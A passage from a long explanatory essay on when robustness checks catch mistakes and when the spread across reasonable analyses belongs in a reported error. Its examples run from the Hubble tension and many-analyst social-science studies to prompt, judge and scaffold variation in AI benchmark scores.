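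Unlike power, severity depends on the discrepancy the analyst found. A check with σΔ = 0.5 and a threshold of 2σ has a power of 50 per cent against a shift of 1.0. Discrepancies of 0 and 0.9 both pass, but the severity against that shift is 98 per cent for the first and 58 per cent for the second. An analyst who records only "passed" therefore loses useful information.

Cousins (2026), in *Examples of statistical practice in elementary particle physics for comparison with Mayo's severity concept*, suggests that particle physicists already deal with the same problem in another way. When they search for a new effect and find nothing, they quote an upper limit on its size instead of just reporting that there is no effect. For the two checks above, the 95 per cent upper limits on the shift are 0.37 and 3.7, which makes the difference between the checks clear. In this simple case, the limit is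 the shift for which the severity is 95 per cent. Cousins does not claim that upper limits and severity always give the same numbers, and says that an earlier attempt to connect them was based on a misunderstanding of severity.

Both methods depend on the right model of the measurement. Cousins mostly sets this problem aside but remarks that most of the famous wrong results in particle physics came from a wrong model of the apparatus or the procedure. A severity of 99.999 per cent applies only to a shift that would appear in the comparison.

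### The Hubble constant

Researchers usually guard against a shared assumption by measuring the same thing with a completely different method. In *A Crack in the Track of the Hubble Constant*, Gueguen (2022) argues that this can backfire if they rely on it too soon.

The Hubble constant is the present expansion rate of the universe, measured in kilometres per second per megaparsec (about 3.3 million light years). The Planck satellite's map of the cosmic microwave background gives 67.4 ± 0.5, if the standard model of cosmology is right. In 2019, the SH0ES team got 74.0 ± 1.4 from a "distance ladder", which uses nearby pulsating stars called Cepheids to calibrate the distances of much more distant supernovae. Three other methods gave values between 73.3 and 73.9. The cosmologists Verde, Treu and Riess argued that unrelated systematic errors were unlikely to have shifted so many results by about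 the same amount in the same direction. Many of their colleagues concluded that the standard model had a serious problem.

One of the three methods used gravitational lensing, in which a galaxy bends the light of a more distant quasar into several images. The quasar flickers, and the flicker reaches us at a different time in each image. The delays give the distances, and hence the Hubble constant, but only if astronomers know how mass is distributed within the galaxy. Different distributions can produce the same images and different values of the constant. The lensing team assumed a simple distribution and got 73.3, with an error of about 2 per cent. Without that assumption, the error for the same seven lenses rose to 8 per cent. A later analysis with looser assumptions and a larger sample gave 67.4, with an error of about 4. (The sample and the assumptions changed together, so the drop of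 5.9 does not show what the assumptions did on their own.)

The agreement between lensing and Cepheids had not revealed this weakness. Gueguen argues that if cosmologists had trusted the agreement, they would have stopped looking for it. She recommends starting with systematic replication, in which researchers change one thing between two measurements and keep the rest as similar as possible. For example, astronomers can replace the Cepheids with red giant stars of a known maximum brightness and keep the rest of the ladder. In 2019, this gave a Hubble constant of 69.8. The distances from the two kinds of star agreed for 28 galaxies but not for the 10 shared galaxies where supernovae had occurred, which told astronomers where to look for the problem. A disagreement between two methods with nothing in common doesn't narrow the search in this way, because the error could be in any part of either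 method.

Gueguen is right that close comparisons are better for locating errors, but the case is weaker evidence that robustness arguments stop people from looking for them, because Treu co-wrote the 2019 argument and also worked on the lensing studies that loosened the assumption.

The lensing result has since moved back up. Birrer, Cappellari and colleagues (2026), in *TDCOSMO 2026*, used 11 lensed quasars and the motions of stars in the lensing galaxies, which help to determine how the mass is distributed. They hid the answer from themselves until they had finished the analysis, and got 71.1, with an error of about 2.4. This is 1.6σ above Planck's value and 0.9σ below the latest Cepheid value, so it does not settle the dispute. Its 3 per cent error is larger than the 2 per cent from seven lenses in 2019, which supports Gueguen's view that the earlier error was too small.

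Astronomers still disagree about the red giants. *Distance-Ladder Measurements of the Hubble Constant* (2026) reports that Cepheids now give a Hubble constant of 73.49 ± 0.93, while the team behind the 2019 red-giant result gets 70.39, with a total error of about 1.9. These values differ by about 4 per cent. However, when astronomers on the SH0ES side measured red giants, the distances matched those from Cepheids to about 0.01 magnitudes, or half a per cent. The choice of star therefore seems to matter less than it did in 2019, and the teams' samples and methods of analysis may matter more.

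The wider disagreement with Planck has become harder to blame on one bad method. Birrer and colleagues cite combined local distance measurements that differ from Planck's value by more than 6σ. They also combined their own result with two methods that do not use the distance ladder, and found a disagreement of 2.7σ. In Staley's terms, the 2.7σ result is weaker evidence but more secure against a fault in the ladder. *A Review on Resolving the Hubble Tension via Late-Universe Physics* (2026) concludes that systematic errors alone are far from enough to explain the disagreement. That may be right, but chance alone would produce a disagreement of at least 2.7σ about one time in 140, so the case for new physics still relies heavily on the ladder.

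### How often published errors are too small

If checks caught nearly every mistake, different teams' measurements of the same quantity should agree within their errors. Bailey tested this with 41,000 measurements of 3,200 quantities, from medicine, particle physics, nuclear physics and comparisons between laboratories. Each quantity had at least five measurements that seemed to be independent. For every pair of measurements x₁ ± u₁ and x₂ ± u₂ of the same quantity, Bailey calculated

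z = |x₁ − x₂|/√(u₁² + u₂²)

which is the difference between them in units of its expected error. Bailey weighted the pairs so that a quantity with many measurements would not dominate. If the quoted errors are right and follow a bell curve, z should exceed 2 about 4.6 per cent of the time.

| Source of measurements | z above 2 | z above 3 | z above 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medicine | 18% | 7.4% | 2.0% |
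| Particle physics | 16% | 7.5% | 2.4% |
| Nuclear physics | 16% | 8.2% | 3.3% |
| Comparisons between laboratories | 35% | 23% | 12% |
| Expected from a bell curve | 4.6% | 0.27% | 0.00006% |

Disagreements of more than 5σ should almost never happen, but in particle physics they occurred in about one in 40 pairs of measurements. If each came from one bad measurement, a little over 1 per cent of the measurements would be badly wrong. Making every error bar somewhat larger would not fix this, because large disagreements are too common compared with small ones. The differences fit a heavy-tailed Student's t distribution with two or three degrees of freedom.

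In the comparisons between laboratories, several laboratories measure the same sample, such as a standard mass or an archaeological find, without knowing the expected answer or each other's results. Their results differed by more than 2σ about twice as often as the physicists' did. One possible reason is that researchers who know the expected answer keep looking for mistakes until they get close to it, and then stop. But the laboratory comparisons also included commercial laboratories and very different kinds of measurement, so the quality of the work may have varied more. Even in the best subset, in which national laboratories compared important standards, 23 per cent of pairs differed by more than 2σ.

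Bailey did not record which checks each team had made, so the study can't show how well checks work, and the disagreements might have been much worse without them. But the study does show that large mistakes or unsuspected effects often remain after whatever checks scientists normally make. Bailey suggests this happens because researchers are unlikely to notice an effect smaller than their expected error, and because they can never change all of the apparatus, methods, theory and people between one measurement and the next.

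### Checks made to satisfy referees

In social science, the main complaint about robustness checks is that researchers run them to defend a result they already believe. The statistician Andrew Gelman admits he has done this. He writes that a researcher trying to silence sceptical referees has every reason to find that the result persists, and "not much is really learned from such an exercise". He and a colleague used to joke that their findings were "robust to coding errors", because fixing bugs in their programs almost never changed the main conclusions. If bugs so rarely affect the conclusions, a stable conclusion is poor evidence that a program has none.

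Gelman (2017), in *Cloak and dagger*, gives an example of how flexible the definition of a pass can be. Researchers studied whether legalising same-sex marriage reduced suicide attempts among LGBT teenagers in the United States, and reported that the rate fell from 28.5 to 24.5 per cent. As a check, they looked for a fall two years before legalisation, when the law could not yet have had an effect. They reported no drop because the change was not statistically significant, but a reader of Gelman's blog noticed that the rate had already fallen by 2.2 percentage points, about half the total fall.

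This was a placebo check, in which the researcher hopes to find nothing. In what Gelman calls a perturbation check, the researcher changes the analysis and hopes to find the same effect again. A modest effect in the expected direction that is not statistically significant can count as a success in either check, because the researcher can say it has the right sign in a perturbation check and call it "zero" in a placebo check. Gelman did not accuse the researchers of bad faith, and he thought their conclusion might well be right.

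*P-hacked Hypotheses Are Deceivingly Robust* (Simonsohn, 2016) describes a mistake that most checks cannot detect, even when researchers run them honestly. If a researcher tests six unrelated, false hypotheses, the probability that at least one is significant at the 5 per cent level is 1 − 0.95⁶, or 26 per cent. The researcher may then publish only that one. As an example, Simonsohn searched a large American survey until he found that people with odd identification numbers were about 11 percentage points more likely to read horoscopes, with p below 0.01. The link had to be a coincidence, because the survey assigned the numbers after people had had the chance to read their horoscopes, and nobody knew their own number.

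Yet the result barely changed when Simonsohn added more control variables. The checks used the same people, and those with odd numbers still happened to read more horoscopes. In Barlow's terms, the coincidence shifts the nominal and varied results almost equally, so the expected discrepancy is close to zero and the checks have almost no power to detect it.

Simonsohn recommends testing a new prediction of the same theory instead. If odd numbers really made people less conventional, they might also make people watch obscure television programmes. This test is useful only if a coincidence in the first result doesn't make the second more likely. Visits to tarot readers would be a bad choice, because superstitious people probably do both. Another option is to check whether the effect is larger where the theory predicts it should be. Simonsohn once found that a magazine's safety ratings affected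 the price of infant car seats on eBay. The magazine advised against buying used seats, so a referee pointed out that the effect should be stronger for new ones, and it was.

Bellemare (2016), in *'Metrics Monday*, defends robustness checks. Economists usually work with data from surveys and records, not experiments, and have many reasonable ways to analyse them. Tables of alternative analyses show that the researchers have not simply published the one version that gave the answer they wanted. In his own work linking farmers' markets to food-borne illness, Bellemare looked at seven illnesses separately because a link with the total but with none of the seven would have been suspicious.

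Bellemare and Simonsohn are mostly talking about different mistakes. Simonsohn accepts in a footnote that checks may help when a false result comes from how a researcher set up the analysis rather than from chance in the sample. Bellemare's tables address problems with the setup, and new data or new predictions address chance. But the tables are convincing only if the researcher did not choose the main analysis for its stability. Spescha, in *Robustness checks*, argues that researchers often do choose it for that reason, and would prefer independent researchers to run the checks, starting again from the first decision.

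In the comments on Gelman's blog, one reader compared robustness checks to a list of frequently asked questions. Someone at a seminar asks whether treating a variable as continuous matters, and the authors report that they tried the alternative and it made no difference. Gelman replied that he had no objection to open-minded exploration, only to "a method whose goal is to demonstrate that your main analysis is OK". The comparison is a good one if people treat each check as answering only its own question, because passing ten checks may resolve ten specific worries and still provide very little evidence about an eleventh.

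### What makes a pass informative

A pass is informative if a mistake would probably have made the check fail. The analyst can sometimes test this by planting a mistake. For example, an analyst worried about a bug that shifts the result by 1.0 can introduce one into a copy of the program, or into simulated data, and see how often the check fails. A commenter on Gelman's blog suggests a similar "biggest fear" check, in which the analyst simulates data that should break the model and sees what happens.

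Data with a known answer are also valuable. Barlow's 2002 paper mentions BaBar's search for a difference between matter and antimatter in certain decays of B mesons. The collaboration applied the same fit to other decays, where no difference should exist, and found no statistically significant one. This check could catch a program that created a false difference, while rerunning the main sample with other bin widths might never reveal the problem. As with any check, the sample has to be large enough, because a result of zero with a large uncertainty would prove little.

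After several passes, a new kind of check is usually worth more than another of the same kind. In the example where half of the possible mistakes are invisible, ten passes leave an 11.4 per cent chance of a mistake. An eleventh check of the same kind would reduce this only to 11.3 per cent, but a check with the same 30 per cent power against the invisible half would reduce it to 8.3 per cent. OPERA's comparison with LVD was a new kind of check because LVD had its own clock.

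## When does the spread across reasonable analyses belong in the reported error?

Several analyses of the same data can be equally defensible and still give different answers. Particle physicists face this problem when no theory tells them which function describes a background. It is usual in economics and social science, because researchers seldom know the true form of the relationship they are studying or everything they need to control for. The analyses may contain no mistake, and there is no input with a known error to vary.

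Economists call almost any rerun of an analysis a "robustness check", whether they are looking for a mistake or swapping one plausible model for another. *How Robust are Robustness Checks?* (Prallon, 2026) found that 52 of the 56 papers published by one applied economics journal in 2023 explicitly reported such checks. Typical examples are dropping suspicious observations, changing the survey weights and adding control variables. Authors often conclude that the results are "qualitatively similar" without saying how large a difference would make them dissimilar.

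The practice owes much to the economist Edward Leamer, who argued for it most famously in a 1983 article, "Let's Take the Con Out of Econometrics". Economists can choose among many sets of control variables, and computers make it easy to search for the set that gives the answer they expected. Leamer wanted them to test every result for robustness. *When should meta-regressions be robust?* reports that leading economics journals now require this. Leamer's own method, extreme bounds analysis, reruns a regression with many combinations of controls and reports the largest and smallest estimates.

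### Running every combination

Multiverse analysis applies the same idea to every kind of decision, not only the choice of controls:

1. The researcher lists the decisions and the defensible options for each, such as two rules for excluding outliers, three sets of controls and two measures of the outcome.
2. Combining every option with every other gives 2 × 3 × 2 = 12 analyses. The researcher drops any combination that makes no sense.
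3. The researcher runs all the remaining analyses on the same data and records each estimate with its confidence interval.
4. The researcher examines how much the estimates vary and which decisions move them.

A specification curve is a graph of the results. The upper panel shows the estimates from smallest to largest, with their confidence intervals. The lower panel has a row for each option, and the dots below an estimate mark the options used to produce it. If all the dots for one outcome measure are on the right, that measure gives the larger estimates.

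*Do scarcity-related cues affect the sustained attentional performance of the poor and the rich differently?* (2025) used a specification curve of 80 analyses, made up of the main analysis and 79 alternatives. Of the alternatives, 63 indicated that the effect was smaller than 0.14 standard deviations, about the smallest effect the study could realistically detect. Another 14 were inconclusive, and 2 gave evidence of an effect. These results support the study's main finding, but they aren't independent evidence because every analysis used much the same participants. Simonsohn, Simmons and Nelson, who described the specification curve in a 2020 article, account for this overlap by shuffling the explanatory variable at random, rerunning every analysis, and counting how often chance alone gives a curve as extreme as the real one.

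A multiverse can't reveal a mistake that all its analyses share. *RobustiPy* (2026), which introduces software for running these analyses, reanalyzes an experiment on whether professional networking makes people feel morally impure. The blog Data Colada had raised suspicions that someone had altered the data, and the experiment was eventually retracted. The outcome had seven survey items, which can be averaged in 2⁷ − 1 = 127 combinations. The specification curves from the published data still seemed to support the hypothesis.

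### Many teams, one dataset

A multiverse contains only the options that one team thought of. The alternative is to give many teams the same data and let each decide how to analyse it.

Breznau, Rinke and colleagues (2022), in *Observing many researchers using the same data and hypothesis*, had 161 researchers in 73 teams test the hypothesis that immigration reduces public support for social policies. Every team received answers to six survey questions about government provision in areas such as pensions, health care and jobs, from 31 countries between 1985 and 2016. They also received the proportion of immigrants in each country and the change in that proportion. The teams submitted their plans before running their models, and everyone who finished became a co-author whatever they found, so nobody had an incentive to produce a striking result.

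The teams produced numerical results from 1,253 models. About a quarter of the estimates were significantly negative, as the hypothesis predicts, 17 per cent were significantly positive, and the rest were not distinguishable from zero. Some teams drew separate conclusions for the two measures of immigration, which made 89 conclusions in all. Of these, 54 rejected the hypothesis, 23 supported it and 12 called it untestable with these data. (The paper gives the 23 as 28.5 per cent, but it is 25.8.)

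Breznau and colleagues then tried to explain the variation using 107 decisions that at least three teams had made, the participating researchers' expertise and prior beliefs, and the experimental conditions. Together, these accounted for less than 5 per cent of the variance in the estimates. Breznau and colleagues attribute the rest to "idiosyncratic" decisions. Rerunning a team's program on the same data should give the same answer, so this unexplained variance is not random in the way that measurement noise is. Much of it probably comes from decisions that matter only in combination. Breznau and colleagues looked for such interactions, but with 71 teams they could include only seven at a time.

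Engzell (2023), in *A universe of uncertainty hiding in plain sight*, objects that the teams tested several hypotheses, not one. Two measures of immigration and six survey questions make twelve hypotheses before anyone chooses countries or years. Much of the variation was between models from the same team, and the 174 estimates in the earlier study, which the teams first reproduced, had a similarly broad range. Engzell adds that most of the new estimates were close to zero, which agrees with that study's largely negative conclusion.

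In *Reply to Engzell* (2023), Breznau and Rinke say they wanted to imitate a common situation, in which researchers have a hypothesis and data that seem suitable for testing it, rather than to find the best test. That is a fair defence of the design, but it means the spread reflects the vagueness of the question as well as uncertainty about the answer. An earlier study with a similar problem asked 29 teams whether football referees treat darker-skinned players differently, and their answers ranged from a modest negative effect to a strong positive one. According to *Marital status and risk of cardiovascular disease* (2025), sociologists who later reanalysed that study found that the teams had interpreted the question in four different ways.

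These topics may also have been unusually contentious. Aczel, Szaszi and Clelland (2026), in *Investigating the analytical robustness of the social and behavioural sciences*, report a broader test that took one claim from each of 100 published studies and had at least five researchers reanalyse each claim. Of 504 reanalyses, 74 per cent reached the original conclusion, 24 per cent found no effect or were inconclusive, and 2 per cent found the opposite effect. Effect sizes were much less stable, with only 34 per cent of the new estimates within 0.05 standard deviations of the original and 57 per cent within 0.20. Results were more stable for experiments than for observational studies, perhaps because experiments leave fewer decisions open. The reanalysts had seen the original papers, which may have made their answers more alike, although some may have wanted to find something different.

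The spread between teams' results can be as large as the ordinary statistical error. Menkveld, Dreber and colleagues (2024) had 164 teams test the same finance hypotheses on the same data, and they call this spread the "nonstandard error". Their working paper, *Non-standard errors* (2021), describes it as "on par with standard errors". The spread fell after the teams received peer feedback, which suggests that some of it came from choices the teams did not defend when questioned.

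### Billions of regressions

Ganslmeier and Vlandas (2025), in *Estimating the extent and sources of model uncertainty in political science*, used computing power instead of teams. They studied four topics: the generosity of welfare states, democratisation, public services in Chinese regions, and trust in institutions. For welfare states, they chose 18 explanatory variables from earlier research, which can be combined in 2¹⁸ − 1 = 262,143 ways. They ran each combination with:

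- seven samples of countries and three periods;
- six measures of generosity;
- four arrangements of fixed effects, which remove constant differences between countries or years;
- three ways of calculating the standard errors.

Multiplying these gives 396,360,216 regressions, which yielded about 3.6 billion estimates. Most of the 18 variables were significant in only 20 to 40 per cent of the models, and nearly all had many significant estimates in each direction. Results for democratisation and public services were similarly unstable. Those for trust in institutions, where the survey was much larger, were more stable.

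To find out which decisions mattered most, Ganslmeier and Vlandas picked a model at random, changed one decision, and recorded whether the estimate moved between "positive", "negative" and "not significant". They repeated this 50,000 times for each variable. Changing the countries or years had far more effect than changing the controls. A separate analysis with a neural network showed that the choice of outcome measure also mattered more than the controls. Extreme bounds analysis varies only the controls, so it would have missed the main sources of instability.

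The 20 to 40 per cent figure is not the probability that a variable has an effect. The threshold for significance was p < 0.1, or about 1.64 standard errors, so a trivial change from 1.7 to 1.6 standard errors makes an estimate non-significant. Smaller samples also give fewer significant results even when the effect is the same. Few political scientists would defend all 262,143 sets of controls. Ganslmeier and Vlandas anticipated this objection and got similar results from the best-fitting tenth of models, but a model that fits well can still estimate a causal effect badly. If a university degree raises earnings partly by leading to a better occupation, controlling for occupation improves the fit but hides part of the degree's effect.

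Ganslmeier and Vlandas's results are evidence that checking one decision at a time can miss a great deal, as it can when a physicist varies one simulation setting at a time. The results are weaker evidence that "nothing is robust", and Ganslmeier and Vlandas say in a later article, *Assessing the degree and drivers of sensitivity in political science*, that they do not mean this.

### Is the spread an uncertainty?

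Adding the standard deviation of the estimates to the reported error has several problems.

The analyses are not a random sample from any population. Suppose two methods give 10 and 14, with a standard deviation of 2.8. If the researcher adds eight trivial variants of the first method, each giving 10, the mean falls from 12 to 10.4 and the standard deviation falls to 1.3, although the variants add no information. Many-analyst studies are less open to this kind of manipulation, but researchers who trained in the same department may all choose the same method for reasons unrelated to whether it is right.

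Some of the analyses may be wrong. In the immigration study, several teams changed their results after the organisers found coding mistakes or mismatches between the intended models and the code. Including such mistakes in the spread would make the careful teams' results look less certain.

The analyses may also have different estimands, the exact quantities they are meant to estimate. If a policy raises incomes by 10 in cities and 14 in villages, both numbers are right. Reporting 12 ± 2.8 would present a real difference between cities and villages as uncertainty. The researcher should report both effects or decide which population the question is about.

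Finally, some of the spread comes from chance variation that the statistical error already covers. Suppose many unbiased methods each have a statistical error of 0.5, and the estimates from any two have a correlation of 0.8 because they share data. Chance alone will typically produce a standard deviation across methods of 0.5 × √(1 − 0.8), or about 0.22. Adding this spread to the reported error would count the same chance variation twice.

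The spread belongs in the reported error when the analyses estimate the same quantity, each is still plausible after a search for mistakes, and there is no good reason to prefer one. The choice of analysis is then an uncertain input, like the choice between background functions, and the same rough formulas for differences between models apply. If there is a good reason to prefer one analysis, the others are checks on it, and the error should stay as it is.

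### Testing for exact agreement

Lu and White (2014) show in *Robustness checks and robustness tests in applied economics* that a coefficient which hardly changes as economists add or remove controls may still lack the causal meaning they want, because every version may omit the same important variable. Such stability is not necessary for causal meaning either, since a bad control can shift a good estimate, as occupation does in the example of the university degree.

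They propose a version of Hausman's test to check whether all the specifications estimate the same thing. If the estimates pass, the researcher can combine them into a more precise one.

Testing whether the estimates are equal is useful when theory implies that several sets of controls should all give the right answer. A rejection then shows that at least one assumption is wrong. But economists often run checks that they don't expect to give exactly the same answer. For example, two definitions of "merit pay" cover slightly different groups of workers, and with a large enough sample the test will reject equality however small the difference is.

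### The robustness radius

Prallon's alternative asks how far the checks are from the main result instead of whether they are identical to it. Let θ₀ be the estimand of the main analysis, and let θ₁ to θₘ be the estimands of m checks. For a chosen distance b, the hypothesis is

H₀: the largest of |θ₀ − θ₁|, …, |θ₀ − θₘ| is no more than b

The robustness radius is the smallest b for which a test at the 5 per cent level does not reject H₀. To find it, a computer starts with a value of b and finds the set of true values that satisfies H₀ and is closest to the estimates, allowing for their errors and correlations. If even that set is too far from the estimates for chance to explain the difference, the test rejects H₀ and the computer tries a larger b.

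With only one check, the radius is roughly the discrepancy minus 1.64σΔ, or zero if that is negative. The first three columns of the table below follow Prallon's example, in which the main estimate is 0, the check gives 1.5, and each has a standard error of 1.

| Correlation between the estimates | σΔ | Robustness radius | Discrepancy plus 1.64σΔ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.41 | 0 | 3.8 |
| 0.5 | 1.00 | 0 | 3.1 |
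| 0.8 | 0.63 | 0.36 | 2.5 |
| 0.9 | 0.45 | 0.75 | 2.2 |
| 0.99 | 0.14 | 1.27 | 1.7 |

The radius is a lower limit on the disagreement, so a small radius doesn't necessarily mean the analyses agree. In the top row, the radius is zero because the comparison is too noisy to show a difference, and the true values could easily be 3 apart. A researcher could therefore get a small radius just by running very imprecise checks.

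Jaeger's *Robustness?* (2026) provides the missing upper limit, the "minimum equivalence bound", which is the smallest tolerance within which the data allow the researcher to judge the estimates equivalent. For two estimates, a bound of this kind is roughly the figure in the last column. Jaeger applied the bootstrap-based method to five prominent economics papers. It confirmed some of their robustness claims, but in other cases the apparent agreement reflected imprecision. Reporting both limits is sensible.

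Prallon's main application is to a 2023 study by Massenkoff and Wilmers of American workplaces between 1974 and 1991. They found that wages were lower where managers had discretion over pay than where fixed rates applied. One version of their analysis compared similar jobs in the same city, industry and year, and gave a coefficient of −0.077. Another version also removed differences between workplaces that stayed constant over time, and gave −0.008. They checked both by changing the survey weights and the definition of discretionary pay.

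| Main estimate | What the checks changed | Robustness radius | Radius as a share of the estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.077 | Weights | 0.0066 | 9% |
| −0.077 | Definition of discretionary pay | 0.0121 | 16% |
| −0.008 | Weights | 0.0060 | 75% |
| −0.008 | Definition of discretionary pay | 0.0012 | 15% |

Prallon calls a result "robust with respect to sign" if the radius is smaller than the estimate, and every row meets this condition. Prallon acknowledges that the condition is weak. In the third row, a change of weights can remove three quarters of the effect. Nearly all of that comes from weighting each job by its number of employees, which reduces the estimate to −0.002. Massenkoff and Wilmers traced the change to the largest 5 per cent of jobs, which contain 54 per cent of the workers. Leaving those jobs out of the employee-weighted analysis halves the radius.

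The weights matter because they change the estimand. Counting each job once gives the effect for an average job, and counting each employee gives the effect for an average worker. If discretionary pay has less effect in large jobs, the two estimates should differ. A radius of 0.0060 is a good sign that they do, but it isn't an uncertainty in either estimate.

### Hacking intervals

Coker, Rudin and King (2018), in *A Theory of Statistical Inference for Ensuring the Robustness of Scientific Results*, ask whether another honest researcher, making different but reasonable choices, could reach a different conclusion. Their "hacking interval" runs from the smallest to the largest result that any acceptable analysis would give, without singling out one as the main result. "Hacking" here means working through the options in good faith, as at a hackathon, not cheating.

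In the simplest version, the researcher states which choices are acceptable. One of their examples predicts the value at a new point by averaging the values of its k nearest neighbours. The best fit is k = 5, which gives a prediction of 0.60. If any k from 3 to 7 is acceptable, the hacking interval is the range of the resulting predictions, 0.57 to 0.70. The researcher has to justify the limits of 3 and 7, perhaps by citing the values that others in the field have used.

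Reporting the spread across reasonable analyses sometimes strengthens a conclusion. To study smoking and bone fractures, researchers can match each smoker with a similar non-smoker in many reasonable ways. Coker and colleagues do not think it makes sense to assign probabilities to these choices, which may depend on the popularity of a program or the order of the data. They describe an analysis in which a computer searched all the reasonable matchings for the one least favourable to a link. With at least 30 pairs in which only one person had a fracture, the largest p-value was 0.003. The link was therefore significant whichever of these matchings the researcher chose, though this does not rule out other differences between smokers and non-smokers.

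Another version, the tethered hacking interval, doesn't require a list of choices. It covers the results of every model that fits the data nearly as well as the best one. The seven good readings from the start average 1.239. If we measure a constant's fit by the sum of its squared distances from the readings, and accept any constant whose sum is at most a sixth above the minimum, the acceptable constants run from 1.231 to 1.247. This is exactly the ordinary result of 1.239 ± 0.008. Coker and colleagues prove that tethered intervals match profile-likelihood intervals whenever fit is measured by the likelihood. An analyst who added a tethered interval to the statistical error would therefore count the same uncertainty twice.

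An interval that spans the results from a stated set of choices does not include their statistical errors. Adding trivial variants does not narrow this interval, as it would a standard deviation, but a single bad analysis can widen it greatly. The list of acceptable choices therefore matters most, and it is best to write it before seeing the results.

### When the main result is itself in doubt

Suppose the main analysis gives 12.1 ± 0.5 and an alternative gives 12.9 ± 0.5, with a correlation of 0.9. The standard error of the difference, σΔ, is then 0.22, so the difference of 0.8 is 3.6σ. The test rejects exact agreement, the robustness radius is about 0.43, and the hacking interval is 12.1 to 12.9. The researchers should first try to find out why the two analyses differ. If they can't, what to report depends on how much they trust the main analysis.

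A researcher with good independent reasons to trust the main analysis can report 12.1 ± 0.5 and give the radius separately. Prallon designed the radius for this case. It assumes that the main analysis is right and that the checks may be slightly biased, so adding 0.43 to the error would contradict that assumption.

If the two analyses are equally credible, 12.1 ± 0.5 understates the uncertainty. Prallon recommends methods that build a confidence interval from all the candidate analyses. The simplest takes every value that either interval covers, which here gives 11.6 to 13.4. This range contains the true value at least 68 per cent of the time if either analysis is right. The hacking interval of 12.1 to 12.9 has no such guarantee, but it shows how much of the range comes from the choice of analysis. The formula for two models of equal standing gives 12.5 ± 0.5 ± 0.6, which is easier to combine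 with other results but depends more on the two models being typical of the plausible ones.

The wage study shows why this judgement has to come first. Massenkoff and Wilmers did not say clearly whether they preferred −0.077 or −0.008. The checks on weights and definitions give a radius of 0.0121 around the first estimate and 0.0060 around the second. Neither radius reflects the 0.069 gap between the estimates, which is more than five times as large as either. Part of the gap may reflect a difference in estimands, because the second analysis estimates the effect only from workplaces that changed how they set pay. A reader who wants to know how much discretionary pay lowers wages needs the authors to say which comparison answers that question, or to report both.

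## Which changes to an AI benchmark are checks, and which measure uncertainty?

A benchmark is a fixed set of questions or tasks used to measure what an AI model can do. People often rerun a benchmark with a reworded prompt, another judge or a new random seed, and have to decide what to do when the score changes. As in the wage study, that decision depends on the estimand.

### How a benchmark produces a score

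A typical test of a language model works like this:

1. The evaluator chooses the questions, usually a published set.
2. A prompt template wraps each question in instructions, such as a request to answer with a single letter.
3. The model writes an answer. The sampling settings include the temperature, which controls how much randomness goes into choosing each token (a word or part of a word), and the token budget, which limits the length of the answer. A model that works as an agent also has tools and a scaffold, the software that runs them.
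4. A scorer marks the answer. It may be a rule that extracts a letter and compares it with the answer key, or a second language model acting as a judge.
5. The average mark is the score.

Evaluators make these choices differently even for simple tests. Epoch AI's *Why benchmarking is hard* compares four public programs that run GPQA-Diamond, a set of 198 difficult multiple-choice science questions. Each program has its own template, and the default temperatures range from 0 to 1.

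In *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, Miller (2024) treats a benchmark's questions as a random draw from a much larger set of similar ones. The standard error of a score s on n questions, each marked right or wrong, is then √[s(1 − s)/n]. A score of 80 per cent on 1,000 questions has a standard error of √(0.8 × 0.2/1000) ≈ 0.013, or 1.3 percentage points.

*Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) divides this error into data noise, which comes from which questions are in the set, and prediction noise, which comes from the randomness of the model's answers. Suppose the model always gets 600 of the 1,000 questions right and has an even chance on each of the other 400. If the claim is only about these 1,000 questions, the error is just the prediction noise on the 400, which is √(400 × 0.25)/1000, or 1.0 point. If the claim covers similar questions too, the error also includes data noise,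 because another sample might have contained more hard questions, and the total is 1.3 points. Averaging many runs would reduce the error almost to zero for these exact questions, but only to 0.8 points for similar ones.

*Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, from the US standards agency NIST, makes the same distinction between "benchmark accuracy" and "generalized accuracy". Two models can differ significantly in the first but not in the second, so an evaluator has to say which one an error bar describes.

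Miller warns against lowering the temperature just to get a steadier score. At temperature zero, the model in the example might always get 200 of the doubtful questions right and always miss the other 200. The score would still be 80 per cent, and it would be the same on every run. But the error for similar questions would still be 1.3 points, and averaging over runs could no longer reduce it.

### Which claim is the score supporting?

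Suppose an evaluator rewords the template and the score falls from 80 to 77 per cent. If the claim is "this model scores 80 per cent with the published template", the rewording is a check. A large shift is a reason to look for a mistake, such as answers the scorer cannot parse. If there is no mistake, the 80 per cent and its error bar do not change, because the claim covers only the published template.

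If the claim is "this model answers about 80 per cent of such questions correctly, however people ask them", the published template is one of many the evaluator could have used. The evaluator should expect the wording to have some effect, and the range of prompts that people write determines how much to vary it. Varying the wording is therefore an uncertainty evaluation by both of Barlow's questions.

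The table applies the same reasoning to eight common changes.

| Change | It is a check when | It measures uncertainty when |
|---|---|---|
| Rewording the prompt | The claim concerns one published template | The claim covers prompts that users might write |
| Reordering the answer options | The claim concerns the printed order | The claim covers any order, so the evaluator averages over random ones |
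| Random seed | The settings should make every run identical | The model's answers are random, and the claim concerns their average |
| Question subset | Parts of the set should agree, apart from chance | The questions stand for a larger set, and the scatter between them gives the error |
| Judge model | Each answer has a right verdict | The verdicts are matters of opinion, and several judges are equally credible |
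| Answer-extraction rule | Almost always, since the rule should find the answer the model gave | Some answers are still ambiguous after a person has read them |
| Token budget | The limit should be too high to matter | The claim covers users with different limits |
| Tool setup | The setups should be equivalent, like two copies of one environment | The claim covers the setups that developers might choose |

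An error estimated from the scatter between questions can be too small when the questions come in groups. One reading test that Miller examined has 9,622 questions about 588 passages. A model that misunderstands a passage may get several of its questions wrong, and allowing for this raised the standard error from 0.44 to 1.34 points.

Changing the token budget or the tools often changes the estimand. Epoch AI found that one open model, gpt-oss 120B, needs more than 32,000 tokens for GPQA-Diamond, and that some companies hosting it set lower limits. If the claim is about what the model knows, a cut-off answer is a mistake in the test. If the claim is about a product with a limit of 8,000 tokens, the cut-off answers are real failures, and a run with 32,000 tokens measures something else. In neither case is the difference between the two scores part of the uncertainty.

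Tools matter even more. On SWE-bench Verified, which tests whether models can fix real software bugs, Epoch AI reports that switching the scaffold changes the score by up to 11 per cent for GPT-5 and up to 15 per cent for Kimi K2 Thinking. A claim about GPT-5 needs to allow for this difference unless it is limited to one named scaffold.

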